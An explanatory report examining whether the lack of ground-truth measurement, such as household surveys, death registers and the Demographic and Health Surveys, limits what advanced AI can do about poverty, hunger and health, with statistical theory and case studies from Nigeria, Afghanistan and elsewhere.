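# Whether missing ground-truth measurement limits what advanced AI can do about poverty, hunger and health

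## What ground truth is and why its absence might limit AI

In statistics and machine learning, ground truth is a direct measurement of the outcome a model is meant to predict. For poverty, it is what a household consumed; for malnutrition, a child's weight and height; and for disease, a cause of death. Researchers train models on these measurements and check the models' predictions against them. In rich countries, tax offices, clinics and registries routinely collect much of this information. In the poorest countries, it comes mainly from interviewers who travel to a sample of villages, and many places go years without a visit. Governments and aid agencies hope artificial intelligence (AI) will help them reach people who are poor, hungry or ill. Researchers disagree on whether missing measurements limit that help, or whether money, delivery and politics limit it first.

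Nigeria lacked detailed ground truth on poverty in 2020, when its government was planning emergency cash transfers in response to COVID-19. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) reports that the country had no comprehensive register of households and that a door-to-door count was impractical during the pandemic. The best poverty figures were for the country's 37 states, but Nigeria has 774 local government areas and 8,808 wards, the smallest units. The most recent large health survey had interviewed households in only 13.8% of the wards.

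The two researchers offered a map instead. A model trained on the wealth of the surveyed households used satellite images and other geographic data to estimate wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in the country. The government used the map, and payments began in January 2021, eventually reaching one million people. Smythe and Blumenstock say the map was feasible only because good survey data existed to train the model, and they warn against replacing surveys with such maps.

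### How a household survey produces ground truth

The survey behind that map is part of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the main source of comparable health and household data in some 90 low- and middle-income countries. ICF International's *Demographic and Health Survey Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012) explains how households are chosen. Staff start from the census, which divides the country into small areas and gives a count of households in each. They draw a random sample of these areas, called clusters, in which an area's chance of selection is proportional to its number of households. A listing team visits each chosen cluster, sketches a map and records every dwelling and the head of every household. Staff in the central office then pick households from the list, usually 20 to 30 per cluster. Interviewers may not substitute other households, which keeps them from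 favouring people who are easy to reach.

A few thousand interviews can stand for a whole population because statisticians know each household's chance of selection and can therefore calculate a margin of error. Suppose a region has X households and the survey draws n clusters there. A cluster with x households in the census enters the sample with probability nx/X. If the listing team finds x* households in it and interviewers visit m of them, each household's overall chance of selection is (nx/X) × (m/x*). If the census is accurate, x equals x*, and the chance is nm/X for every household in the region. If the census is old, the two counts differ, and statisticians have to correct for the difference with weights.

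Inside the household, interviewers question women aged 15 to 49 and weigh and measure young children. To record child deaths, they ask each woman about every child she has borne, including the age at which any child died. In emergencies, other teams run narrower surveys of child malnutrition, known as SMART surveys. UNICEF or a charity usually leads these with the health ministry, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute.

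All of this is slow and expensive. In *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2020) put the cost of one national survey at $1.5 million to $2 million and noted that the whole operation takes several years. Such a survey gives national and sometimes regional figures, but rarely local ones. In one example from the DHS manual, about 29% of one-year-olds have had all their vaccinations. Estimating that share to within six percentage points either way requires selecting 3,747 households in a single region, because only about one household in nine has a child of that age. On the same assumptions, matching this precision in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas would require selecting about 2.9 million households, compared with the 40,427 covered by the country's 2018 survey.

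Ground truth also contains errors, so a model can appear wrong when the mistake is in the survey. Burke and colleagues report that changing the recall period or the list of items interviewers ask about can push estimates of household spending more than 25% below those from careful diaries. A sample of ten or twenty households gives an unbiased but noisy picture of their village. To protect privacy, survey organisations shift the published location of each cluster by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, so a model may learn from an image of the wrong place. There is also no single agreed measure of hunger. Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* reports that the usual indicators often show different trends and differ on which countries are worst off.

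### Consumption, assets and proxies

A household is in consumption poverty when its consumption per person falls below a set line. In the Nigerian study the line was 377 naira a day, or $1.05 at 2018 rates, and 40.5% of the population lived below it. Measuring consumption takes a long interview about what the family ate, bought and grew, which the DHS does not attempt. Its interviewers instead ask about possessions such as a refrigerator or a car, the floor and toilet, and electricity and water. *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* notes that the surveys first included these questions for health reasons. A television, for instance, meant that a household could receive public health messages. Researchers later saw that the answers could also indicate living standards, and combined them into a single score, the asset index. The score only ranks households against others in the same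 population.

A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for an outcome that is hard to observe, such as a metal roof, night-time light or the pattern of a person's phone calls. A label is one ground-truth value attached to one case in a model's training or test data, such as a village's measured poverty attached to its satellite image. The labels are often asset scores, which themselves substitute for consumption. In Nigeria, for example, Smythe and Blumenstock took the poverty rate from consumption data but then counted the 40.5% of households with the lowest asset scores as poor.

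A household's consumption and its asset score can rank it differently. After a failed harvest, a family eats less but keeps its brick walls and radio, so its consumption falls while its asset score does not. Family members can share a roof but cannot eat the same food, so a family of nine and a family of three with the same possessions may eat very different amounts per person. Filmer and Scott (2008), in *Assessing asset indices*, found that the rankings agree least where food dominates spending and most where temporary shocks and measurement errors in spending are small. But their conclusions about inequality in schooling, health care use and child mortality held up under either measure.

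The choice of poverty measure can greatly affect which places are selected for help. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared an asset index from Sri Lanka's 2012 census with estimates of consumption poverty in 331 administrative divisions. The asset index identified 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss the other eight. The true overlap is uncertain because the consumption figures were also modelled, partly from the same census.

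### The claim that AI cannot replace measurement

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers by verifying a formal proof or running a program's tests. A developer can therefore let an AI system make thousands of attempts and train it on the successes, without gathering data outside the computer. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A computer cannot check in the same way whether a family in an unvisited ward lived on less than 377 naira yesterday. A model can estimate poverty in all 8,808 wards within minutes, but nobody knows how far off the estimates are until interviewers survey households.

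Some people who work with these data conclude that better AI will not help much without better measurement. Bo Andree and three colleagues argued in the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) that "no amount of algorithmic sophistication can resolve basic uncertainty". At the time, hunger monitoring was shrinking, and the latest poverty survey was more than five years old in most low- and middle-income economies. Where information is scarce, analysts with a more advanced model still cannot know whether, where or how fast hunger is getting worse.

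Kalle Hirvonen and Jessica Leight of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) reached a similar view in *As AI reshapes development research*, published by IFPRI in May 2026. They argue that AI has already made processing and analysing data fast and cheap, but that large surveys, national statistical systems and local researchers remain scarce and AI cannot replace them. They call these the binding constraints, meaning that while they are in short supply, more of anything else adds little. They see no reliable alternative to collecting data in person on poverty rates, crop yields and children's measurements. They expect AI to make each survey more productive, but write that it "can never pull data from thin air".

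Both articles argue for spending on surveys, and both come from institutions that depend on surveys or help to pay for them. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but neither article tests it against a rival explanation. There is also pressure to cut costs. When the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded forecaster of acute hunger, resumed work in June 2025 after a shutdown, The Independent reported growing demand to know whether AI models could do the job more cheaply.

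### A hard limit, a price, or no limit in practice

The claim can mean that missing measurement sets a hard limit on what AI can do. If two villages look identical in every record available to a model, but people are hungry in only one, any method will give both villages the same estimate and be wrong about at least one, however well the model reasons.

In *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, three World Bank researchers trained four models, from simple linear regression to deep learning, on an Afghan household survey from 2011/12. They then used the models to estimate poverty in 2016/17 from facts that change slowly, such as housing, possessions and education. Poverty had risen from 38.3% to 54.5%, but the models estimated it at between 34% and 43%, because families in crisis still had the same houses and schooling. The researchers call the constraint "informational, not algorithmic". In Rwanda,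 where possessions increased along with living standards, all four models did well with the same kind of information.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) offers similar evidence from nine African countries. Linear regression explained between 12% and 50% of the variation in household consumption. A more flexible machine-learning method never improved on that by more than two percentage points, and it did slightly worse in five of the countries. A third method might still do better. The case for a hard limit would be stronger if models of very different strength kept making the same error, and the error fell only when someone added a new measurement. The case would be weaker if a stronger model, using the same old records, detected a change that a later survey confirmed.

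On a milder reading, help still arrives when data are missing, but it costs more, comes later or reaches fewer of the right people. The Afghan test fits this reading too. When the researchers added a few facts that change quickly, such as whether a family had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, linear regression put poverty at 53.3%, close to the true figure. A short follow-up survey with 10 to 20 questions can collect such facts at a fraction of the cost of a full one. Andree and colleagues describe the damage partly in these terms, as wider margins of uncertainty and longer delays. Supporting this reading would take a programme that does some good with poor data and an estimate of how much more the same budget would achieve with better data. A ministry that cannot afford even the short survey, however, faces something close to a hard limit.

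Measurement may also not be the binding constraint. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that the constraints AI is best placed to ease may not be the ones that hold poor countries back in the long run. A new diagnostic test still needs trained staff and a working supply chain, and a tax tool achieves little if nobody will enforce the law against the powerful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, frames the general question in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence achieves when the other inputs stay fixed.

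World Bank publications give different answers about what limits AI. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could deliver a century of development in a decade if governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality, but it does not list data among those gaps. The report it announced, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), adds that 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68% lacked consistent internet access. It also finds that governments in developing countries cite skills and connectivity as the main obstacles to using AI in frontline services, and data as the main obstacle in back-office work. The main constraint may therefore depend on the task, and for deciding which wards receive cash, which is back-office work, it may be data.

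Evidence for this last reading would be cases where officials had accurate information and aid still did not arrive, or where better data changed no decision. A programme that had enough money and a working payment system but sent its cash to the wrong villages would be evidence against it. Clear cases of either kind are hard to find because funding and measurement tend to fail together. According to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), humanitarian funding for food crises fell while needs grew, and the data systems behind the analysis were increasingly at risk over the same period. If hunger worsens in a country that has lost both its surveys and its food aid, the outcome alone cannot show which loss did the harm. Separating the two effects requires a comparison in which the measurements change and the budget does not, or the reverse.

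## Statistical theory: what better reasoning can extract from fixed data

If the data stay the same, a better model can remove only part of the prediction error. Learning error is the part that a better method or more training cases could remove. Irreducible error is the part that remains for any model using the same information. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) used this split in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* to study why predictions of teenagers' school grades go wrong, but it applies equally to estimates of hunger or poverty.

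### How the two errors add up

Suppose a model estimates the hunger rate in each village from its features, meaning recorded facts such as rainfall, distance to a road and the share of metal roofs. Lundberg and colleagues call cases "observationally identical" when they have the same value on every feature. A model gives identical villages the same estimate, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the group's true mean. An estimate can therefore miss because the village differs from the mean of its group, or because the model has that mean wrong. On average, the two parts add up exactly:

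E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the hunger rate, X the features, f(X) the model's estimate and E an average over villages. The left side is the expected squared prediction error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes within a group of villages that share the same features. The last term is the learning error, the squared gap between the model's estimate and the group's true mean. There is no third term because the model's error about the mean is the same for every village in a group, and the villages' deviations from that mean cancel out.

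Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of hunger rates between villages is 100, the irreducible error is 40 and the learning error is 25. The total error is 65, so the model accounts for 35% of the variation. Researchers write this share as R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. A better model trained on the same villages might cut the learning error to 10 and raise R² to 0.50. A flawless model would reach the maximum of 0.60. Labels from more villages also reduce only the learning error, so they can't raise R² above 0.60 either. If interviewers asked in every village how many meals people ate yesterday, and this cut the irreducible error to 15, the maximum would rise to 0.85.

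New features can also make learning harder. The families in the school-grades study had 12,942 features each. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer, the possible combinations would far outnumber the people who have ever lived. An expert could cut the list to 1,000 and allow only an effect for each feature and each pair of features, but the model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from a few thousand families.

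| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Better model, same data | No change | Falls |
| More labelled cases | No change | Falls |
| New feature measured for every case | Falls if the feature adds information | May rise if labelled cases are few |
| Different outcome to predict | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

### Two villages that look the same

The case for a hard limit rests on the irreducible term. Suppose two villages match on every feature, but 10% of people are hungry in one and 50% in the other. If a model estimates g percent for both, its average squared error is 400 + (g − 30)², in squared percentage points. The best estimate is 30%, which still leaves an error of 400. A stronger model can bring g closer to 30 but cannot reduce the 400. Labels from more villages of the same kind would only make the estimate of their average more precise.

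How much this matters depends on the decision. If the two villages are the same size, 30% is exactly right for them combined, so a ministry can set a regional food budget without knowing how they differ. But an aid worker with enough food for one village can't use that figure to decide where to take it. Lundberg and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when the people in it differ widely.

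The argument's premise is hard to establish in practice. Two satellite images never match pixel for pixel, and with thousands of features hardly any two cases agree on all of them. An analyst therefore has to show that the remaining differences carry no information about hunger, which is much harder than showing that current models find none. If one image shows fewer animals in the pens, for example, and that turns out to indicate hunger, then some of the error that looked irreducible was learning error. The mathematics proves that a limit exists, but not how large it is in a real dataset.

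### Errors in the labels

Some of a model's apparent error may come from the labels used to test it. Suppose each label equals the truth plus random noise that averages zero and is independent of both the truth and the model's estimates. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. Write V for the variance of the truth, N for the variance of the noise and M for the model's mean squared error against the truth. Testing against noisy labels adds N to both the error and the total variance:

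observed R² = 1 − (M + N)/(V + N) = [V/(V + N)] × [1 − M/V] = reliability × true R²

If the true values have variance V = 100, the label noise has variance N = 25 and the model's mean squared error against the true values is M = 10, then the model's true R² is 0.9 and the reliability of the labels is 0.8. Measured against the labels, the model's error is 35 out of a variance of 125, so the observed R² is 0.72. A perfect model would score only 0.8 against them.

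Surveys that visit only ten or twenty households per village can produce labels this noisy. If village poverty rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, random samples of 20 households give a reliability of about 0.79, and samples of 10 give about 0.66. Researchers often test satellite poverty maps against such labels.

The formula can correct a model's score only if someone knows how reliable the labels are. An observed R² of 0.72 could come from an excellent model and noisy labels or from a weaker model and perfect ones. Telling them apart requires more measurement, through repeat interviews or larger samples in at least some villages. The independence assumption can also fail. If families in better houses regularly under-report their spending, a model that uses housing will learn the under-reporting, and the evaluation will count this as accuracy. The correction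 doesn't help when the label measures something else, such as an asset index used in place of consumption.

### Evidence from predicting people's lives

Sociologists have run the largest tests of what better models can do with rich social data. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their households, using surveys from birth to age nine. Teams could see the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families, and the organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, report best R² scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for job loss. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the original account of the contest, reports that the best predictions were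 only slightly better than a simple benchmark's.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child's grades had been far from the prediction. Some predictions missed because of later events. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed and the girl began to struggle at school. One boy had spent the term in question taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. Another girl did unexpectedly well, perhaps because of help from a neighbour and grandparents that the survey had not recorded. In other cases the survey had asked the right question too coarsely. A girl who physically fought with her mother could choose nothing stronger than "not very close". The interviews did not identify a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

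*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026) used the same survey on a much larger scale, predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features recorded by age nine. For each outcome, the study compared the best of up to 15,160 models with a regression on a single feature. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.01. The one-feature regression did better for 31% of outcomes. Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.53, but the one-feature regression also scored 0.53.

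Noisy labels may explain part of this. Scales that combine several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, as one would expect if combining answers cancels out random errors. The study also had data on only 2,121 families and did not separate irreducible error from learning error. Cantrell and colleagues used widely available methods and left open whether newer ones, such as models pretrained on many different data tables, would do better.

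These were also forecasts six years ahead, and a death or a failed harvest in that time can change a household's circumstances. Estimates of who is hungry today, made from today's data, avoid this problem, so the scores probably understate how accurate poverty mapping can be. The problem returns when the latest data are old, because a model that relies on a five-year-old survey misses five years of such events.

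A Dutch contest more directly compared the value of better models, more cases and better questions. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). One version of the task used government registers, with about four million training cases. The other used a detailed survey, with only 987 training cases whose outcomes were known. The organisers scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the people who had a child and falls as it raises more false alarms.

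The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey group. After adjustments for this, the survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, so the registers still had no advantage despite their size. Much of the survey's strength came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. That answer alone gave a score of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models beat it.

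More advanced methods and more cases helped little. On the register data, a fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. Adding cases beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. The contest took place in 2024, so it did not include the much stronger language models of late 2026.

Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that even a model with all the relevant information would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. The best model scored lower, which they attribute to imperfect data, imperfect methods and chance events they had not simulated, but they cannot say how much each contributes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, argues that the data and the processes that generate them limit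 life-outcome prediction more than the choice of modelling technique does. The Dutch results fit that view, although they cover only one outcome in one rich country.

### What a better reasoner could still add

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" in these conclusions. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to an information set, meaning the features and labels researchers have at the time. They divide the remaining error into parts due to the model, badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured features, and pure randomness. Better research can reduce every part except the randomness. In their view, nobody can know how close current predictions are to the final limit, because nobody can measure the randomness on its own.

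Lundberg and colleagues would accept much of this, since they define irreducible error by the task and say that changing the task can reduce it. The disagreement matters most when someone concludes that an outcome is unpredictable because certain models failed to predict it. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that conclusion requires models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. Researchers must also rule out missing features and a badly defined outcome as causes of the failure. The Fragile Families Challenge had varied models but three times as many features as families. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the contest shows that accuracy is low on the kind of data typically available, but not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

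A better reasoner might also find useful inputs that others have overlooked. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used short essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11, imagining their lives at 25. A language model turned each essay, typically about 250 words, into a list of numbers, and other algorithms used these to predict how far the child would get in education by age 33. The essays alone gave an R² of 0.26, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for a family-background model similar to the benchmark in the Fragile Families Challenge. Adding teachers' assessments and genetic data to the essays raised R² to 0.38.

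This is the clearest evidence here that AI can extract more from existing records. The essays had been available for decades, but earlier methods could not make full use of them. Villages without a recent survey may have similar neglected records, such as clinic notes or local radio broadcasts. But the gain from stronger models may level off. Wolfram found that two generations of OpenAI's language models gave much the same results, although both beat an older model. The method also depended on a cohort study that had collected the essays, followed the children for 22 years and recorded their education. Without those education records, no one could have trained the model or discovered that the essays were informative.

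Theory can reduce learning error by narrowing down what a model has to learn. In a small example from Cantrell and colleagues, a regression limited to one automatically chosen feature used a child's sex to predict height at 15 and reached an R² of 0.33. The researchers then added the child's height percentile at nine, an obvious choice to anyone who knows how children grow. R² rose to 0.62, which equalled the best result from a blind search through thousands of models. A reasoner with broad knowledge of farming, prices and disease could make many such choices when labels are scarce. In 2024, Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that experts had comparable knowledge about the course of people's lives, and it is not known whether advanced AI could develop it.

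The most promising use of better reasoning may be to decide what to measure next. If two groups of villages look alike in the existing data, a good analyst can work out which question would distinguish them most cheaply. In the Dutch contest that question was about intentions, and in the Afghan poverty test it was whether a family had recently eaten meat or sugar. A few well-chosen questions can be more useful than millions of extra records, but an interviewer or an AI system calling by phone still has to obtain the answers.

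### Predicting who is poor and knowing what helps

Even a perfect estimate of who is poor would not show which programme would help them. Aid agencies, for example, usually send food to the villages that need it most, so villages that receive food aid may be hungrier than villages that do not. A model can correctly use aid as a sign of hunger, but an official who concluded that the aid caused the hunger would cancel it and make things worse. Wolfram similarly notes that predicting education from essays doesn't explain why the two are connected.

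The effect of a cash grant on a household is the difference between what it consumes with the grant and what it would have consumed without it. Nobody can observe both, so there is no ground truth for the effect on a single household, and even a complete register of everyone's consumption would not contain it. Randomised trials estimate the average effect instead. They assign the grant by lottery, so the households that receive it and those that don't are alike on average beforehand, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes afterwards is the estimate.

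Better reasoning can help here without a new trial. An AI system could search old records for situations that resemble a lottery, such as an eligibility cut-off where families just below it received aid and nearly identical families just above it did not. It could also combine the results of earlier trials to judge what might work in a new place. Each method needs an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm, for instance that families on either side of the cut-off were alike, or that people in the new place will respond as people did elsewhere.

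A more accurate prediction may also fail to improve outcomes. If every family in a district gets the same grant, ranking them more accurately by poverty doesn't change who gets money. If officials do use the ranking, the poorest family may still gain less from a seed voucher than a slightly richer neighbour with land to plant. Lundberg and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether decisions based on the predictions lead to better outcomes. Their earlier working paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), notes that the relationship between accuracy and impact can be complex and depends on context.

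Finding out what helps still requires ground truth, but not necessarily everywhere. A trial of cash grants has to measure consumption or children's weight at the end to show whether the grants worked, but it can do so in a sample of a few thousand households. Choosing which of Nigeria's 8,808 wards should receive the money requires an estimate for every ward.

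## Audits of what is measured and what is not

Estimates for every ward have to start from existing measurements. Several organisations keep inventories of these measurements, recording when a country last ran each kind of survey, how many of its births and deaths are officially registered, and who pays for the work.

### How old the surveys are

In May 2026, *The State of Development Data* (Prinsloo and Stacy, 2026) reviewed national statistics for the World Bank. In nearly six in ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey was more than five years old. The median year of the latest survey was 2020 for poverty, 2019 for employment and 2015 for health. More than 30 economies had no survey from the past five years on employment, health, business, agriculture or poverty. Another 46 had a recent survey on only one of these five subjects.

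The World Bank (2025) had no poverty estimate of its own for 47 economies, mostly because they lacked survey data. Until September 2025 it gave each of them the average rate for its region. It now predicts their poverty rates from a few facts available for nearly every country. This slightly raises the global rate, because the missing countries tend to be poorer than their regions. They hold less than 3% of the world's people, so the choice of method has little effect on the global figure, but it determines the whole estimate for each of these countries.

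A poverty figure from a ten-year-old survey may still be close to the truth if poverty in the country has hardly changed. To find out how far off the old figure is, someone has to run a new survey and compare the results.

### What a new survey found in Nigeria

In a 2018/19 survey in Nigeria, 34.2% of people were below the international extreme poverty line, now $3.00 a day after adjustment for price differences between countries. The World Bank extrapolated from that survey and estimated a rate of 34.8% for 2022. Prinsloo and Stacy report that a new survey later gave 41.8% for the same year. Nigeria had roughly 220 million people in 2022, so the seven-point gap is about 15 million people.

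To make such an extrapolation, statisticians take every household's consumption in the last survey and multiply it by a single factor. They then count the share of people who fall below the line. The factor comes from the national accounts, the official record of the whole economy. Mahler and Newhouse (2024), in *Changes to the Extrapolation Method for Global Poverty Estimation*, describe the rule for low- and lower-middle-income countries, in which 70% of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) per person passes through to household consumption:

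consumption now = consumption at the survey × (1 + 0.7 × g)

Here g is the growth in real GDP per person since the survey. If g is 10%, a household living on $2.85 per person a day moves to about $3.05 and leaves poverty. The method assumes that everyone's welfare grows at the same rate and inequality stays constant, according to an older version of the World Bank's handbook.

The extrapolation can therefore fail in two ways. Average consumption may fall further than GDP per person suggests, or poor households may lose more than rich ones. Nigeria shows signs of both. Average consumption fell by 6.7% from 2019 to 2023, according to a World Bank report covered in The Guardian Nigeria's *World Bank*. Poor households also faced steeper price rises. The World Bank's *From Policy to People* (2025), a presentation on the Nigerian economy, tracks the eight foods that poor households eat most, including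 rice, yams and maize flour. Their average price rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024, faster than food prices in general. Some of that increase came after the survey, and neither source estimates how much each problem contributed to the error.

GDP itself can be badly measured. When Ghana updated its national accounts in 2010, its reported GDP rose by more than 60%, and three-quarters of the increase came from services that the old method had undercounted. Prinsloo and Stacy found that 52 economies still report GDP using a manual from 1993. If statisticians overlook a growing part of the economy, their growth figures will be wrong, and so will any poverty estimates based on them.

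A better model might have detected some of the rise in Nigerian poverty. In *Poverty in Nigeria in 2023*, Eigbiremolen, Lakner and colleagues (2026) combined the 2018/19 survey with macroeconomic trends in microsimulations, which can change households' consumption by different amounts. The results confirmed the broad increase. This is evidence against a hard limit, because the old survey and the economic data together contained more information than the simple rule had used. But the researchers already had the new survey's results, so this was not a blind forecast.

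Mahler and Newhouse tested a new rule on many countries and found that it reduced the average error by 7.5%. They estimate that this is 60% of the reduction possible with the available information, which would mean that even the best rule could remove only about an eighth of the error. Reducing it further would require new information.

Even after new interviews, the exact level of poverty in Nigeria remained uncertain. A second survey found that extreme poverty had risen from 37.1% in 2018/19 to 48.3% in 2023/24. Eigbiremolen and colleagues point out that conditions were volatile, especially in 2023, so surveys done in different months could give different results. Estimates also depend on the price data used to compare countries. When the World Bank adopted newer price data and adjusted its poverty line to match, its estimate for Nigeria in 2017 changed by about eight percentage points,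 or 15.2 million people, without any new interviews. Still, both surveys found a large increase that the extrapolation had missed.

In March 2026, the World Bank (2026) added a new survey for Pakistan, whose previous one dated from 2018. The extreme poverty rate for its region, which runs from North Africa to Pakistan, was revised from 11.8% to 14.4%, which added 21 million people. The global total rose by only about 8 million because revisions elsewhere partly offset the increase. So a global figure can be nearly right while the figures for individual countries are far off. The Nigerian and Pakistani surveys both raised the poverty count, but two cases are too few to show that extrapolations usually underestimate poverty.

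Processing and releasing Nigeria's new survey results also took more than a year. Interviewers had finished by December 2023, but in October 2024 the World Bank (2024) still did not have the household records and was publishing a poverty rate from 2018. The new data entered the Bank's global estimates in 2025.

### Births, deaths and causes of death

Ground truth on deaths comes mainly from official registers and from doctors who certify the cause. In much of Africa most deaths go unregistered, and many registered deaths have no medical certificate or official cause, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. India registers most deaths, but most entries give no cause. The missing records are unlikely to be a random sample, because doctors are less likely to certify the cause when someone dies far from a hospital. A model trained on the certified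 deaths could therefore be wrong about deaths in remote villages even if it is accurate for those in city hospitals.

Statisticians cannot tell from a birth register alone what share of births it misses, so they need a separate count of children. Household surveys can supply this count by asking parents. The standard measure is the share of children under five whose births the authorities have recorded. Surveys can also help identify causes of death. In some countries, interviewers carry out "verbal autopsies", asking relatives about the illness that came before a death.

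International agencies fill the remaining gaps with models. Their statisticians gather a country's available measurements from surveys, censuses and partial registers, and fit a trend through them. Where a country has few measurements or none, they rely more on conditions such as its income and on data from similar countries. The published tables show a figure for every country and year, so readers can easily mistake an estimate for a count.

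The death toll from COVID-19 shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Researchers estimated that excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, were three to five times the confirmed global count, with a margin of error of around ten million in either direction. The official count was clearly far too low, since even the most conservative estimates were about three times as high. But the true toll remained uncertain by millions, especially in countries that do not report deaths. There, two competent teams can make different reasonable assumptions and get different tolls, and more computing power will not help determine which is right.

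Many of these models depend heavily on one survey programme, the DHS. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) cites UN Population Division figures on the data behind the UN's 2024 population estimates. In the least developed countries, the DHS supplied 57% of the data on under-five mortality, 48% on adult mortality and 24% on fertility. Our World in Data counts 24 countries where the DHS was the only source behind the UN's maternal mortality figures. A better model could use these surveys more efficiently, but in those 24 countries there would be no other measurements of maternal deaths to check its estimates against.

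Some health data exist but have not been published. In December 2026, Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* reported that the United States had again failed to release HIV data, so outsiders could not judge whether its spending was saving lives as intended.

### The Demographic and Health Surveys after 2025

The DHS began in 1984 to track fertility. It grew to cover child and maternal health, nutrition, HIV, malaria, domestic violence, water and sanitation. Each survey usually included 5,000 to 30,000 households, and a new round followed roughly every five years. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the programme's main funder, and the American company ICF International ran it.

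The last USAID contract was worth $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029 (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, Devex). That is about $47 million a year, less than 0.1% of the US aid budget. Between 2018 and 2024, governments and other donors added $1.46 for every dollar USAID put into a survey (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues 2026, *In the wake of USAID cuts*), so USAID paid roughly 40% of the cost.

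The US government terminated the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Our World in Data counted 23 countries that were preparing surveys or already collecting data. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to the British Parliament, reported that 25 countries had surveys in progress and that about 60 planned surveys were affected in total. In ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, interviews were complete but the analysis and reports were not. South Africa had been due to start fieldwork in 2026 for its first DHS in a decade. A few surveys, such as those in Ethiopia and Zambia, continued with other funding.

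In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of $39 million for just under three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates grant comes to about $13 million a year, a little over a quarter of what USAID had been paying. ICF reopened the data archive to new projects and began releasing new datasets. In January 2026, The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced the programme's "continuation and revitalization". Jerving found a smaller staff, 16 surveys under way and a pause in the regular revision of the core questionnaire.

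By May 2026 the programme had 15 surveys under way and had released six new datasets in six months. ICF was also developing AI tools to process survey data and draft reports. But in August 2026 Abdel Ghany reported that the emergency money was being used to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Training for national statisticians and research on survey methods had stopped. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a UN task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said he didn't really know what the search for a lasting solution would produce.

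The cuts do not explain most of the gaps that Prinsloo and Stacy found. The median country's latest health survey dated from 2015, which means much of the ageing happened while USAID was still paying for surveys. The cancelled surveys will widen the gaps over the next several years, as countries that expected a new round keep relying on the old one. Cuts in the same period also affected censuses, health information systems, civil registers and hunger monitoring, which leaves statisticians with fewer substitutes for the surveys.

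Abdel Ghany and colleagues want a different programme rather than a full return to the old one, which they note was expensive and let an American company decide who could use the data. They would prefer cheaper surveys led by the countries themselves, with shared standards to keep results comparable. They also report that users in some countries have been unable to get DHS data or findings, sometimes because the results were politically unwelcome. More money for interviews would not give those users access.

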